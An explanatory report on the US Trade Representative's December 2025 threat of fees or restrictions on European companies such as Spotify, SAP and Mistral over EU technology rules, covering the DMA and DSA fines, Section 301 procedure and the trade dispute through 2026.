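# The US Trade Representative's December 2025 threat to retaliate against European companies over EU technology rules

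## The EU's technology rules and the American complaint, up to December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that conducts US trade policy, warned on the social network X that it might impose fees or restrictions on European services. It accused the European Union and some member states of discriminating against American technology companies, and named nine European companies that operate freely in the United States, including Spotify, SAP, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral. The complaint was already years old, and it grouped together two EU laws on online platforms, the EU's much older competition law, and taxes that some member states levy on digital revenue.

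### The laws and the taxes

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) sets conduct rules for the largest digital platforms. The rules apply to "gatekeepers", and a company is presumed to be one if it meets several size thresholds. It must have had a turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it must offer the same "core platform service" in at least three member states. That service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running. There are ten kinds of core platform service, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, browsers, cloud computing and online advertising. A company that meets the thresholds can still argue that it is not a gatekeeper, and the European Commission,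 the EU's executive, can designate a company that does not meet them if its position is just as entrenched.

The duties begin six months after designation. A gatekeeper may not combine a user's personal data across its services without consent, or rank its own products above similar ones from rivals. It must let app developers tell customers about offers elsewhere, open its operating system to other companies' app stores, and give makers of rival hardware and software free access to the features that its own products use. If it runs a search engine, it must share anonymised search data with competing engines on fair terms. The Commission alone enforces these rules, and can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% if the company repeats a breach within eight years.

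The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content, advertising transparency and wider risks to the public. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and to minors, according to Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London. They must also pay for independent audits, publish an archive of their advertisements and open data to researchers. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but a company can avoid one by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision. *The Commission takes the lead*, a review of DSA cases by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, reports that the Commission alone enforces the systemic-risk duties. National regulators supervise most smaller services.

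Digital services taxes are separate from both laws. They are national levies on the revenue that large digital firms earn in a country, and the Commission can neither collect nor repeal them. The US government has objected to them for years. Bloomberg's *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax* reports that in 2025 Congress considered a "revenge tax" on countries with levies it deemed discriminatory, and Canada scrapped its own levy hours before it was due to start.

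EU competition law bans cartels and the abuse of a dominant position by any company in any industry. The Commission has to prove dominance and abuse case by case, after the fact, whereas the DMA's duties apply in advance and need no such proof. The EU wrote the DMA because antitrust enforcement was slow. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, quotes Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, calling such enforcement "time- and resource-intensive". Section 301 is the US law that lets USTR respond to foreign practices with tariffs, fees or restrictions. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, is separate from all of these EU rules.

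### The penalties of 2025

In 2025 the European Commission imposed four large fines on American technology companies. It fined Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025) and Google €2.95 billion for abusive practices in online advertising technology (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, 2025). It also fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes X's conduct, and the Commission's register of DSA cases, *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, gives the date of the fine.

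| Date | Company | Fine | Legal basis | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Apple | €500 million | DMA | Kept app developers from freely telling App Store customers about offers outside the store |
| 23 April | Meta | €200 million | DMA | Did not offer users a version of its service that uses less of their personal data |
| 5 September | Google | €2.95 billion | Competition law | Favoured its own advertising technology over that of rivals, to the detriment of advertisers and publishers |
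| 5 December | X | €120 million | DSA | Breached three transparency duties; among the faults were a paid "blue checkmark" that deceived users and an unreliable advertising archive |

The four fines total €3.77 billion. Google's fine, 78% of that total, came from an antitrust case and not from the DMA or the DSA, so repealing both laws would not have spared Google. President Trump nevertheless called the fine "discriminatory" (Tamsut, 2025, *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*).

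The DMA fines were also small compared with what the law allows. A company with a turnover of €7.5 billion could face a fine of €750 million, but Apple, whose turnover is many times larger, was fined €500 million.

### Do the rules discriminate?

On the day of the USTR post, Representative Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, told a House hearing that the DMA tests whether a company is "large, successful, and, most importantly, American" (Smith, 2025, *The Trump administration says it could go after Spotify*). He was wrong about "American", because the tests in the law's text concern turnover, market value and users, and the law applies wherever a gatekeeper has its seat. He was right in his other complaint, that the DMA does not test whether consumers have suffered harm.

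Most gatekeepers are American. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists seven. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are American, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is Chinese. Booking.com has its headquarters in Amsterdam but belongs to an American group, Booking Holdings. ITIF treats Booking as European and so counts five American firms, but by ownership there are six. The five big American companies run 21 of the 23 services that the Commission has designated, and the other two are Booking.com and TikTok. Both DMA fines of 2025 were against American firms, as were the first non-compliance investigations, which the Commission opened in March 2024 into Apple, Meta and Google.

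ITIF argues from this pattern that a rule which burdens American companies nearly every time it is applied works as a trade barrier, however neutral its wording. High thresholds leave smaller European rivals free to do what a gatekeeper may not. The bans apply without any showing of harm, and a company cannot defend itself by proving that its conduct helps competition. The duties to share data and open up systems then pass valuable assets to competitors, some of them Chinese. ITIF also points out that some countries have drafted similar laws without such high revenue thresholds, and those laws might cover domestic firms as well. The list of covered services lends the argument some further support because it omits music streaming, so Spotify could not become a gatekeeper for streaming however large it grew. ITIF slightly overstates how rigid the bans are, since a gatekeeper may limit outside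 apps and access to its systems where security strictly requires it, and may ask for the suspension of a duty that would endanger its business in the EU.

The European answer is that a law about the largest platforms will mostly cover American companies because most of the largest platforms are American. ITIF itself quotes the 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness, according to which only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European. It is hard to think of an honest size threshold that would cover Google and Apple and also a balanced mix of nationalities. The Commission also designated ByteDance and Booking.com when they met the criteria.

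Chinese shopping platforms are a more awkward case for Brussels. In the European Commission's DSA register, AliExpress reports 104 million monthly users in the EU, Shein 108 million and Temu 75 million. All three are far above the DMA's threshold of 45 million, yet none is a gatekeeper. This may be justified, because the DMA also requires 10,000 business users established in the EU, sustained over three years, and a marketplace whose sellers are mostly in China could fall short. The user figures alone do not show whether these platforms meet that requirement, but a charge of unequal treatment would have to rest on the comparison with them.

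The charge is much weaker under the DSA. By Peers's count, nearly half of the companies in its top tier are not American. By 16 December 2025 the Commission had opened formal proceedings over ten platforms. Three were American (X, Facebook and Instagram), and the other seven were TikTok, AliExpress, Temu and the pornography sites Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos.

By December 2025, X had received the only DSA fine, while AliExpress and TikTok had ended cases, or parts of them, with binding commitments. The Commission accepted one set from TikTok on the day it fined X. An American critic could object to this difference, but American companies can also offer commitments, and the Commission later fined non-American companies: Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July. The AliExpress fine was a record, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces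 After Record AliExpress Fine*, and more than four times X's fine. Both cases dated from 2024, so the Commission did not start them in response to the American threat, although the size and timing of the fines are open to interpretation.

Whether the rules are discriminatory therefore depends on how the word is defined. The DMA's burden falls almost entirely on American firms, but there is no proof that the Commission treats them worse than non-American firms in the same position, and the DSA record suggests that it does not.

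### The digital clause of the Joint Statement

By the autumn of 2025 the Americans were also complaining that the EU was breaking a promise it had made in that summer's trade deal. President Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had struck the deal at Turnberry in Scotland in late July, and the two sides published its terms on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025). The United States set a tariff of 15% on most European goods, and the EU agreed to drop its tariffs on American industrial goods. In point 17, the two sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers." The EU also confirms that it will not introduce network usage fees, which would charge online services for the traffic they send over telecoms networks, and both sides rule out customs duties on electronic transmissions.

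Jamieson Greer, who heads USTR, reads that first sentence broadly. Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) reports his claim that the deal contains "language about no discrimination against US digital actors" and a promise of fair treatment. The clause does not contain those words. Greer's reading requires the further inference that discriminatory rules are unjustified barriers, so a promise to address barriers covers the DMA and the DSA. That inference is not far-fetched, because the EU levied neither network fees nor duties on electronic transmissions at the time, and the United States would have gained very little from a clause that covered nothing else.

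The Europeans emphasise the word "unjustified", because they regard their digital laws as justified and so outside the promise. The rest of the document supports their reading. In it the EU undertakes to deal with American concerns about its deforestation rules, its carbon border levy and two directives on corporate sustainability, all of them named, but the document never mentions the DMA, the DSA or digital services taxes. The negotiators could have named the DMA and the DSA too, though the EU presumably would not have signed if they had. The text contains no promise to change the digital laws or to stop enforcing them. But "address" is vague enough that each government could go on accusing the other of bad faith.

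### Steel for rules

The deal had left steel unsettled. In the European Commission's text, the two sides only "consider the possibility" of cooperating on steel and aluminium, perhaps through quotas that would let in a set amount at a lower tariff. The text does not link metals to digital rules.

In late November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that if Europe wanted a deal on steel and aluminium, it should "reconsider their digital regulations to be more inviting to our big companies". Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition policy, replied, "It is blackmail," in an interview that Politico published on 27 November. She said the digital rulebook "is not up for negotiation" and that the EU respected whatever rules the United States chose for its own market. Both officials' remarks appear in torre.news' *Senior EU official accuses US of 'blackmail' in trade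 talks* (2025).

The fine on X followed eight days later. On 10 December Greer expressed concern at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, about how the EU was following through on its pledges, and gave the reading of the trade deal described above. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, responded on Bloomberg TV on 15 December that the EU had adopted its rules democratically and that "we are going to protect our tech sovereignty". By then, according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025), American officials had made clear that metal tariffs would stay where they were unless the EU eased some of its rules. USTR posted its warning on 16 December.

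### What set off the warning

News agencies gave different causes for the threat. The headline of Reuters' *US threatens countermeasures after EU fine on Musk's X* (2025) linked it to the X fine, though "after" may mean only that the threat came later. Bloomberg presented the threat as a response to European efforts to tax American technology companies, as did *US trade chief criticises India, EU as negotiations drag on into 2026* (Martin, Abramowicz and Burger, 2025), a Bloomberg story from later that week.

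Taxes are the weaker explanation for the threat, although USTR listed "taxes" among its grievances and its mention of "certain EU Member States" fits national levies. Bloomberg's article identifies no new European tax that month. It reports that Washington and Brussels were close to an agreement on how the global minimum tax would treat American firms, so a threat over tax alone would have been oddly timed.

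There is more evidence that the fine prompted the post. The fine came eleven days earlier, and AP's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) noted at the time that it risked rekindling tensions with Washington. Two days after the post, Greer raised EU regulation of technology companies with Šefčovič, according to Bloomberg's *US Trade Chief Criticizes EU, India as Negotiations Drag On* (2025).

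Even so, the fine was one event among several. The Commission had opened a DMA investigation into cloud computing in November, and it added new competition cases about AI in early December. In April 2026, Peter Rough of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, said in front of Greer that the cloud investigation, "among other steps", had led to the post (IELP Blog, *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations*, 2026). USTR complained of a "continuing course" of "lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" without singling out any decision. Most likely, the grievance had built up over months, the stalled talks on steel made a threat useful, and the X fine helped determine its timing.

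## The warning of 16 December 2025 and the Commission's response

### The text of the post

The warning consisted of three short paragraphs and a list. MacDailyNews' *Trump admin warns EU over harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives* (2025) reprints it in full. It does not name any law, including the DMA, the DSA, the AI Act and Section 301, the American law behind the threat. The Verge's *Trump admin threatens retaliation against Spotify and others over EU tech regulation* describes the post as "unsigned", although Smith and SiliconANGLE (2025) attribute its words to Greer. Greer runs the agency that posted it, so he is responsible for it whoever wrote it.

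USTR began by accusing the EU and "certain EU Member States" of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service providers. It gave no examples. The fines are easy to identify, and the taxes must be the national digital services taxes. "Lawsuits" is a loose word for the Commission's administrative investigations, which companies may then challenge in court. USTR probably used "directives" even more loosely, to mean orders in general. In EU law, a directive instructs member states to pass their own legislation, whereas the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act are regulations, which apply directly. USTR's meaning could include orders under the AI Act, but the only hint of AI in the post is that it lists Mistral.

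USTR then said that American companies provide "substantial free services" to Europeans and reliable services to European businesses, and support millions of jobs and more than $100 billion of direct investment in Europe. It gave no source for these figures and no period for the investment. Advertisers pay for many of the free services, and Meta's DMA fine was about the personal data that users give up in exchange. These benefits also don't show that the companies complied with EU law.

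USTR next complained that the United States had raised its concerns for years "without meaningful engagement or basic acknowledgement". The claim about acknowledgement was overstated. The EU had agreed to a clause on digital trade barriers only four months earlier, and Šefčovič had said the day before the post that he was in permanent contact with Greer and Lutnick, according to Bloomberg. USTR had a fair point about engagement, because the Commission had refused to negotiate over its digital rulebook. ITIF quotes Greer as saying in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever".

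European service providers, by contrast, had operated "freely" in the United States for decades. USTR named nine, "among others", that had "hitherto enjoyed" this access. It did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing or say outright that it would act against them, but the word "hitherto" implied a threat, and the press understandably treated the nine as targets.

USTR warned that if the EU and its member states "insist on continuing to restrict, limit, and deter the competitiveness" of American providers by discriminatory means, the United States would have to start using "every tool at its disposal". It set no deadline and did not ask the EU to repeal a law, cancel a fine or drop a case. The EU therefore could not tell what would satisfy the United States, and USTR could declare the condition met at any time.

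USTR said American law permits it to retaliate with "fees or restrictions on foreign services, among other actions". Earlier threats had mostly concerned goods. A presidential memorandum of February 2025, quoted by ITIF, promised tariffs and other responses to discriminatory fines and taxes. In August, according to Smith, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports. The German technology site heise noted in *USA vs Europe's Digital Laws* that the US government was threatening European companies by name for the first time.

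The post ended with a warning to other countries that pursue an "EU-style strategy". Bloomberg suggested that this might be aimed at Australia and the United Kingdom, and ITIF's survey of similar laws adds several more candidates. Britain passed a digital competition law in 2024 and has applied it to Apple and Google, a Japanese law on mobile software took effect in late 2025, and South Korea and Brazil were considering bills. These countries have smaller markets than the EU and less power to retaliate, so they may have been more worried by this warning than Brussels was by the rest of the post.

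### The nine companies

The nine companies come from five member states, with three each from France and Germany. Markeviciute's *US threatens European companies. Why it may not have the desired effect* lists their headquarters, and ITIF describes their US business.

| Company | Headquarters | Business | American business and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Ireland | Technology consulting | $31 billion in annual US sales; a division that works for federal agencies |
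| Amadeus | Spain | Software for travel and hotels | Works with American, Delta, Southwest and United airlines |
| Capgemini | France | Consulting and IT services | 39 of its 56 main partners are US technology companies |
| DHL | Germany | Logistics | More than 500 US warehouses |
| Mistral | France | AI models and chatbots | Sells its models through the big US cloud providers; office in Palo Alto |
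| Publicis | France | Advertising | 56% of its 2025 sales came from the United States |
| SAP | Germany | Business software | A $1 billion contract with the US Army in 2025 |
| Siemens | Germany | Industrial automation, trains, health technology | Bought the US software company Altair for about $10 billion |
| Spotify | Sweden | Music streaming | Relies on US app stores, cloud services and payment companies |

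Markeviciute, whose article appeared on Euronews the week after the post, calls the choice of companies "a mystery". USTR left out other large European service providers, and several of the companies it named depend on American technology companies or bring them business. A fee on Capgemini's services would also hurt the American firms whose software Capgemini installs, and a fee on Amadeus could raise costs for American airlines. Some of the nine companies had themselves criticised EU technology rules.

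Spotify's inclusion is the easiest to explain, because the company has an interest in how the EU enforces the DMA against Apple. Music Business Worldwide's *Trump administration threatens Spotify, other EU firms over ‘discriminatory’ EU enforcement action* reports that Spotify attacked Apple's plan for complying with the law. That does not explain why USTR named a parcel carrier and a train maker. More likely, USTR chose well-known companies that have a lot to lose in the United States and some influence with their own governments. Germany may have looked especially promising because, according to heise, its economics minister, Katherina Reiche, had lobbied for looser digital rules a few weeks earlier, after meeting Lutnick.

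The companies seem not to have responded publicly. The reports by Bloomberg, Reuters and Smith quote none of them, and a supplier to the US Army had little to gain from a public argument with the US government.

### The balance of trade in services

The United States sells far more services to the EU than it buys from it. Markeviciute, citing the Council of the EU, puts the American surplus at over €148 billion, a figure that includes charges for intellectual property as well as professional and IT services. For services that can be delivered digitally, ITIF puts American exports to the EU at $191 billion in 2022 and the surplus at $104 billion.

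These figures seem at odds with the claim that Europe holds American providers back, although the surplus might be larger without the EU's rules. They also show a risk in the threat, because the EU would have much more trade to tax if each side taxed the other's services. But a fee on services would let USTR pressure the EU without reopening the tariff on goods agreed in the Joint Statement.

### How Section 301 works

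USTR did not name Section 301, but its wording follows the statute closely. The phrase "fees or restrictions" on services comes from the statute, and "unreasonable", which USTR used to describe the European measures, is one of the statute's legal tests. When USTR applies that test, it must also consider, where appropriate, the "reciprocal opportunities" that foreign firms have in the United States. The passage about nine European companies operating freely seems to be an early version of an argument about those opportunities.

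The United States Code's *Enforcement of United States Rights Under Trade Agreements* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. USTR opens a case. It can do so on its own initiative, after consulting its advisory committees, or on a petition, which it must accept or reject within 45 days.
2. On the day it opens the case, it asks the foreign government for consultations.
3. It invites public comments with at least 30 days' notice, and holds a hearing if an interested party wants one. If it needs to act fast, it can do this after its decision.
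4. Within 12 months of opening the case, it decides whether the foreign practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, and what to do about it. A case that involves a trade agreement can take up to 18 months.
5. It acts within 30 days of that decision, but can delay for up to 180 days, for example because talks are making progress.
6. The measures lapse after four years unless the petitioner or the American industry that benefits asks to keep them.

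According to ITIF, a committee of officials from several agencies reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but USTR decides, subject to any direction from the president.

The legal tests in Section 301 favour USTR. A practice can be "unreasonable" without breaking an international obligation if it is "unfair and inequitable", so USTR would not have to prove that the DMA discriminates. It would have to show a burden on American commerce, but ITIF cites the Congressional Research Service's view that this test may be less strict than the injury tests in other American trade laws. ITIF also cites industry estimates that complying with the DMA costs each American gatekeeper about $200 million a year. The industry has an interest in that figure, but USTR would decide whether to accept it. European negotiators have long objected that Section 301 is coercive and breaks World Trade Organization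 rules.

The statute does not provide for a fee on a named company, such as Spotify or SAP. It authorises "fees or restrictions on the services of" a foreign country, and action against "any goods or economic sector", including sectors unrelated to the dispute. USTR could therefore respond to a fine on Google with a tariff on perfume, and ITIF suggests luxury goods and cosmetics as targets.

USTR could still come close to singling out individual companies in two ways. It can refuse or restrict the federal licences that some foreign service suppliers need, since each licence belongs to a particular company. This would matter little to most of the nine companies, because selling software, advertising or music generally requires no such licence, but DHL is probably more exposed because it flies freight. USTR could also define a sector so narrowly that it included only one large European company.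 For example, a fee on foreign music-streaming subscriptions would fall mainly on Spotify. USTR would then be using neutral wording that mainly affects one firm, much as it accuses the EU of doing with the DMA's thresholds.

The statute also does not define when a service is "of" a foreign country. Accenture's American division works for American federal agencies, and it is not obvious that this work is an Irish service. USTR would have to settle such questions before it could charge any fees.

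### The port fees on Chinese shipping

USTR had used its power over services months before the December warning. In March 2024 five American unions petitioned USTR over China's support for its shipbuilders, and USTR opened a case on 17 April 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *USTR Investigation on Chinese Shipbuilding Practices Concludes with New Port Service Fees* (2025). USTR announced its measures on 17 April 2025, the last day the statute allowed. The first fees fell due 180 days later, on 14 October.

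Ships with Chinese owners or operators had to pay $50 per net ton, a measure of cargo space, when they called at an American port. The rate was to rise in steps to $140 by April 2028, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Imports via Chinese Built Ships to Cost More Starting This Fall*. USTR's *Notice of Modification of Section 301 Action* (2025) calls these charges "fees on maritime transport services", so they are a precedent for fees on services rather than a tariff.

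The fees applied to broad classes of ship and operator rather than to named firms. White & Case's *USTR Issues Final Section 301 Actions China Shipbuilding Investigation* notes that they also covered most Chinese-built ships with non-Chinese owners and every foreign-built car carrier. USTR treated a service as Chinese if the ship's owner or operator was Chinese, or in many cases if a Chinese yard had built the ship. A similar rule based on ownership could cover the American subsidiaries of European companies.

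The fees lasted 27 days before USTR suspended them for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping. A year later, USTR extended the suspension by two months (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension*). The fees had become a bargaining chip, and perhaps USTR planned to use measures against Europe the same way.

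The precedent has limits. Port fees are easy to calculate and hard to avoid because ships have to dock and their tonnage is on record. Software subscriptions and advertising campaigns do not pass through a port, so USTR would need another way to measure and collect the charge. The Chinese case also took almost 18 months from its opening to the first fee. At that pace, a case against the EU opened on the day of the post would have produced fees in June 2027. USTR could move much faster, because the statute sets a maximum length for a case but no minimum.

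USTR has to publish a formal notice to open a Section 301 investigation, and it had not done so on 16 December. Bloomberg reported that day, citing one anonymous person familiar with the matter, that the United States was preparing an investigation. The next day, Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) described only a "possible" investigation among the measures under consideration. Officials had evidently discussed an investigation, but it is unclear whether they had decided to open one.

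### Support and criticism

American industry groups shared USTR's complaint. Smith names the Computer and Communications Industry Association and NetChoice, whose members include some of the largest platforms. The groups warned that the EU had given other countries "a blueprint" for targeting American businesses. The last sentence of the post reflected the same concern.

Some smaller American technology companies have different interests from the largest ones. Luther Lowe, head of public policy at the startup investor Y Combinator, called the post "a disappointing betrayal of 'little tech'" and argued that the DMA helps American firms win market share, according to an AFP story (LexisNexis, 2025, *U.S. threatens retaliation over ‘unreasonable’ EU tech regulations*). Y Combinator had taken this position before. In March 2025 it wrote to the White House about the DMA's benefits for American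 innovation, and Senator Amy Klobuchar raised the letter with its chief executive (Tan, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). Y Combinator has a stake in the DMA because it invests in startups that could use the access the law forces gatekeepers to give. Lowe's objection still weakens USTR's case, because USTR wrote as though all "U.S. service providers" lost from European rules.

Markeviciute shares much of the American view that Europe overregulates technology, but she objected to the threat as a tactic. She argued that threats of this kind silence the European moderates who agree with that view and help politicians who want more fines and new taxes on American firms.

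### The Commission's reply

The Commission answered within hours. *Spotify, Mistral, others face US retaliation over EU tech laws* (Crofts, 2025) quoted its response at 20:22 GMT on 16 December. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that EU rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU" and that the Commission would continue to enforce them "without discrimination". He said the rules were meant to ensure a "safe, fair and level playing field", the same phrase USTR had used about the American market. He added that the EU was carrying out its commitments under the Joint Statement and remained in contact with Washington, according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, *US threatens countermeasures on European service providers after EU fines* (2025).

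Regnier defended the rules as written and the way the Commission applies them. He did not address the stronger American argument, about where the burden falls in practice. His remark about the Joint Statement also assumed the European interpretation of it.

In the remarks that Reuters, AFP and Smith quote, Regnier made no counter-threat, offered no concession, and did not mention the nine companies or the taxes. This restraint made sense because USTR had posted a warning on X but had not opened a case or made a specific demand. Threatening retaliation would also have put at risk talks in which the EU was still seeking lower American tariffs on steel and other goods.

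## What the United States and the EU did in 2026

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the United States had charged a fee on European services, restricted them, or penalised any of the nine companies. It had put new tariffs on European goods, but on grounds unrelated to technology. It responded to digital rules and taxes mostly with threats.

| Date | American step | Stated ground | Outcome by early December 2026 |
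|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | Alleged censorship of Americans | Imposed |
| 24 February | 10% tariff on imports from around the world | Stopgap after a Supreme Court ruling | Expired in July |
| 15 June | Threat of a 100% tariff on French wine | France's digital services tax | No known tariff |
| Late June | Threat of 100% tariffs on some EU countries | Plans for new digital services taxes | No known tariff |
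| 24 July | 10% tariff on EU goods | Failure to ban imports made with forced labour | Imposed |
| 24 July | Announcement of a Section 301 case | Fines on American technology firms | No known case |
| October | Refusal to lower steel tariffs | Enforcement of the DMA | Tariffs still up to 50% |
| November | Proposal for a 15% tariff on EU goods | Manufacturing overcapacity | Pending |

### The visa bans

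A week after the USTR post, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. The best known was Thierry Breton, a French former commissioner who oversaw the introduction of the DSA and publicly warned Elon Musk in 2024 about X's duties under it. The others run groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German organisation HateAid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress American opinions. The Commission condemned the bans.

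The State Department imposed the bans under immigration law, and none of the five people banned ran a company on USTR's list. Breton had left the Commission in 2024, so he had no part in the fine on X. The bans may still have worried serving officials, who could expect the same treatment later.

### The Supreme Court ruling and the March cases

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed in 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to Wiley Rein's *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations Into Structural Excess Capacity* (2026). These included the 15% tariff on most European goods. After the ruling, Trump could no longer carry out a tariff threat by declaring an emergency, which had been his quickest method.

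The law firm Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) describes what replaced the lost tariffs. Trump first used Section 122 of the Trade Act to set a temporary 10% tariff, which ran until 23 July. Meanwhile, USTR prepared cases under Section 301 of the same act, which requires an investigation. On 11 March it opened cases against 16 economies, including the EU, over "structural excess capacity", its term for industries that produce more than demand justifies. The next day it opened cases against 60 economies, again including the EU, for failing to ban imports made with forced labour. Officials said openly that they wanted to use the two sets of cases to rebuild the lost tariffs.

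Neither set of investigations covered the DMA, the DSA or digital taxes. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) counted four ongoing investigations in March, and the other two concerned Brazil and China. USTR probably put the replacement tariffs first because the temporary tariff was due to expire, while a digital case could wait.

The forced-labour cases also showed how fast USTR could move. It reached its decision after 82 days, and the tariffs took effect on 24 July, 134 days after the cases began and only hours after USTR announced them. The port fees on Chinese ships had taken almost 18 months. The tariff on EU goods was 10%, including ordinary customs duty, lower than the 15% in the Joint Statement.

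Brazil is a closer precedent for a digital case. In July 2025, USTR opened an investigation into Brazil's policies on digital trade and electronic payments, along with unrelated matters such as ethanol and deforestation. The investigation ended a year later with a 25% tariff on Brazilian goods, with exemptions for aircraft, medicines and many other products. USTR chose a tariff on goods over a fee on services, even though the complaint was partly about digital services.

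### Talks and tax threats

In April, Greer confirmed that the United States and the Commission were discussing the DMA. ITIF cites press reports of a planned "dialogue" about how the EU enforces its technology rules on American companies. ITIF supported the talks but had doubts about them because two earlier transatlantic negotiations had failed after many meetings.

USTR kept up the pressure by adding the EU to its annual watch list on intellectual property for the first time, according to MLex's *EU added to USTR Special 301 watch list over IP policy concerns* (2026). The listing itself carries no penalty, whereas the list's most serious category, in which USTR put Vietnam, leads to a Section 301 review.

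On 15 June, shortly before a G7 summit, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital services tax, a 3% levy dating from 2019. Later that month he threatened the same rate on imports from EU countries planning similar taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. The Commission did not give way, according to the headline of China Daily's *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026), and there is no sign that Trump imposed either tariff.

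Both threats targeted goods, so winemakers would have paid for a tax they had no part in. After the Supreme Court ruling, Trump would also have needed a different legal basis, most likely Section 301. USTR had some groundwork for that, because its list of cases, *Section 301 Investigations*, still included investigations it had opened in 2019 and 2020 into digital services taxes in 11 jurisdictions.

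### ITIF's proposal for a DMA case

ITIF published the most detailed American plan for retaliation in June. It wanted USTR to negotiate first and to open a Section 301 case only if talks failed. The case would cover only the DMA, because ITIF thought a single law would be easier to negotiate over than the whole EU rulebook. It would challenge the DMA's fines and restrictions, and its demands that companies redesign products, share data and give rivals access to their technology.

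Besides pointing to the number of American gatekeepers, ITIF argues that the EU meant to single them out. It cites Andreas Schwab, the German member of the European Parliament who steered the DMA through Parliament. Schwab said the law should focus on "the top five" companies and should not include a European one merely to "appease the U.S." His comments help the American side because the text of the law names no nationality. But Schwab was one legislator among many, and the final thresholds were lower than the €8 billion in turnover and €80 billion in market value that Parliament had wanted. Lower thresholds bring in more companies, including European ones if they grow.

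To show a burden on American commerce, ITIF reports that Meta had spent 590,000 working hours on compliance by March 2024. It also cites a study's estimate that the five big American gatekeepers lose between $8.2 billion and $18.1 billion in revenue a year. The DMA is meant to help other companies compete with the gatekeepers, so some of that revenue presumably goes to those companies, including American ones.

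ITIF suggests several ways to retaliate:

- **A tax on European investors.** Congress could revive the "revenge tax" it dropped in 2025. That proposal would have added a surcharge of 5% to 20% on dividends, interest, royalties and business profits.
- **Tariffs on goods.** The United States imports $11 billion to $12 billion of European luxury goods a year, and about $7 billion of beauty products. ITIF considers cars a more provocative target.
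- **Reviews of investment.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign takeovers for security risks, could examine European purchases more strictly and reopen some past ones.
- **Space policy.** European companies depend on American rocket launches, and American regulators began reviewing the terms of foreign access in March 2026.

The tax and the investment reviews could hurt the nine companies. Siemens looks especially exposed, because it bought Altair and Dotmatics, a maker of research software, for about $15 billion in total. Tariffs on perfume and handbags would not affect Spotify or SAP. ITIF does not propose a general fee on European services, the measure USTR had threatened. It also rejects shutting European firms out of government contracts and creating an American copy of the DMA, because it considers both self-defeating.

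American agencies kept doing business with at least one of the nine companies. In December 2025, the month of the threat, the government's purchasing agency announced an 18-month agreement that gave federal agencies discounts on SAP software. Capgemini began to sell its American government business in February 2026, but ITIF attributes the move to pressure from French politicians over the company's work for the US immigration enforcement agency.

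### The Google fine and Trump's announcement

On 21 July, Foo (2026) reported in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* that 25 members of the US House of Representatives had called for trade investigations into the EU's technology rules. They wanted a case covering both the DMA and the DSA, which would have been broader than ITIF's. The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026) reports that they called the rules a de facto tax on American success. Lawmakers critical of the rules also argue that the rules help Chinese rivals and put data at risk. The Commission disputes this.

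Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. It found that Google displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services more prominently in search results than rivals' services. It also found that Google stopped app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its Play store and from completing sales outside the store. Google had 60 days to comply or face further fines, according to 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

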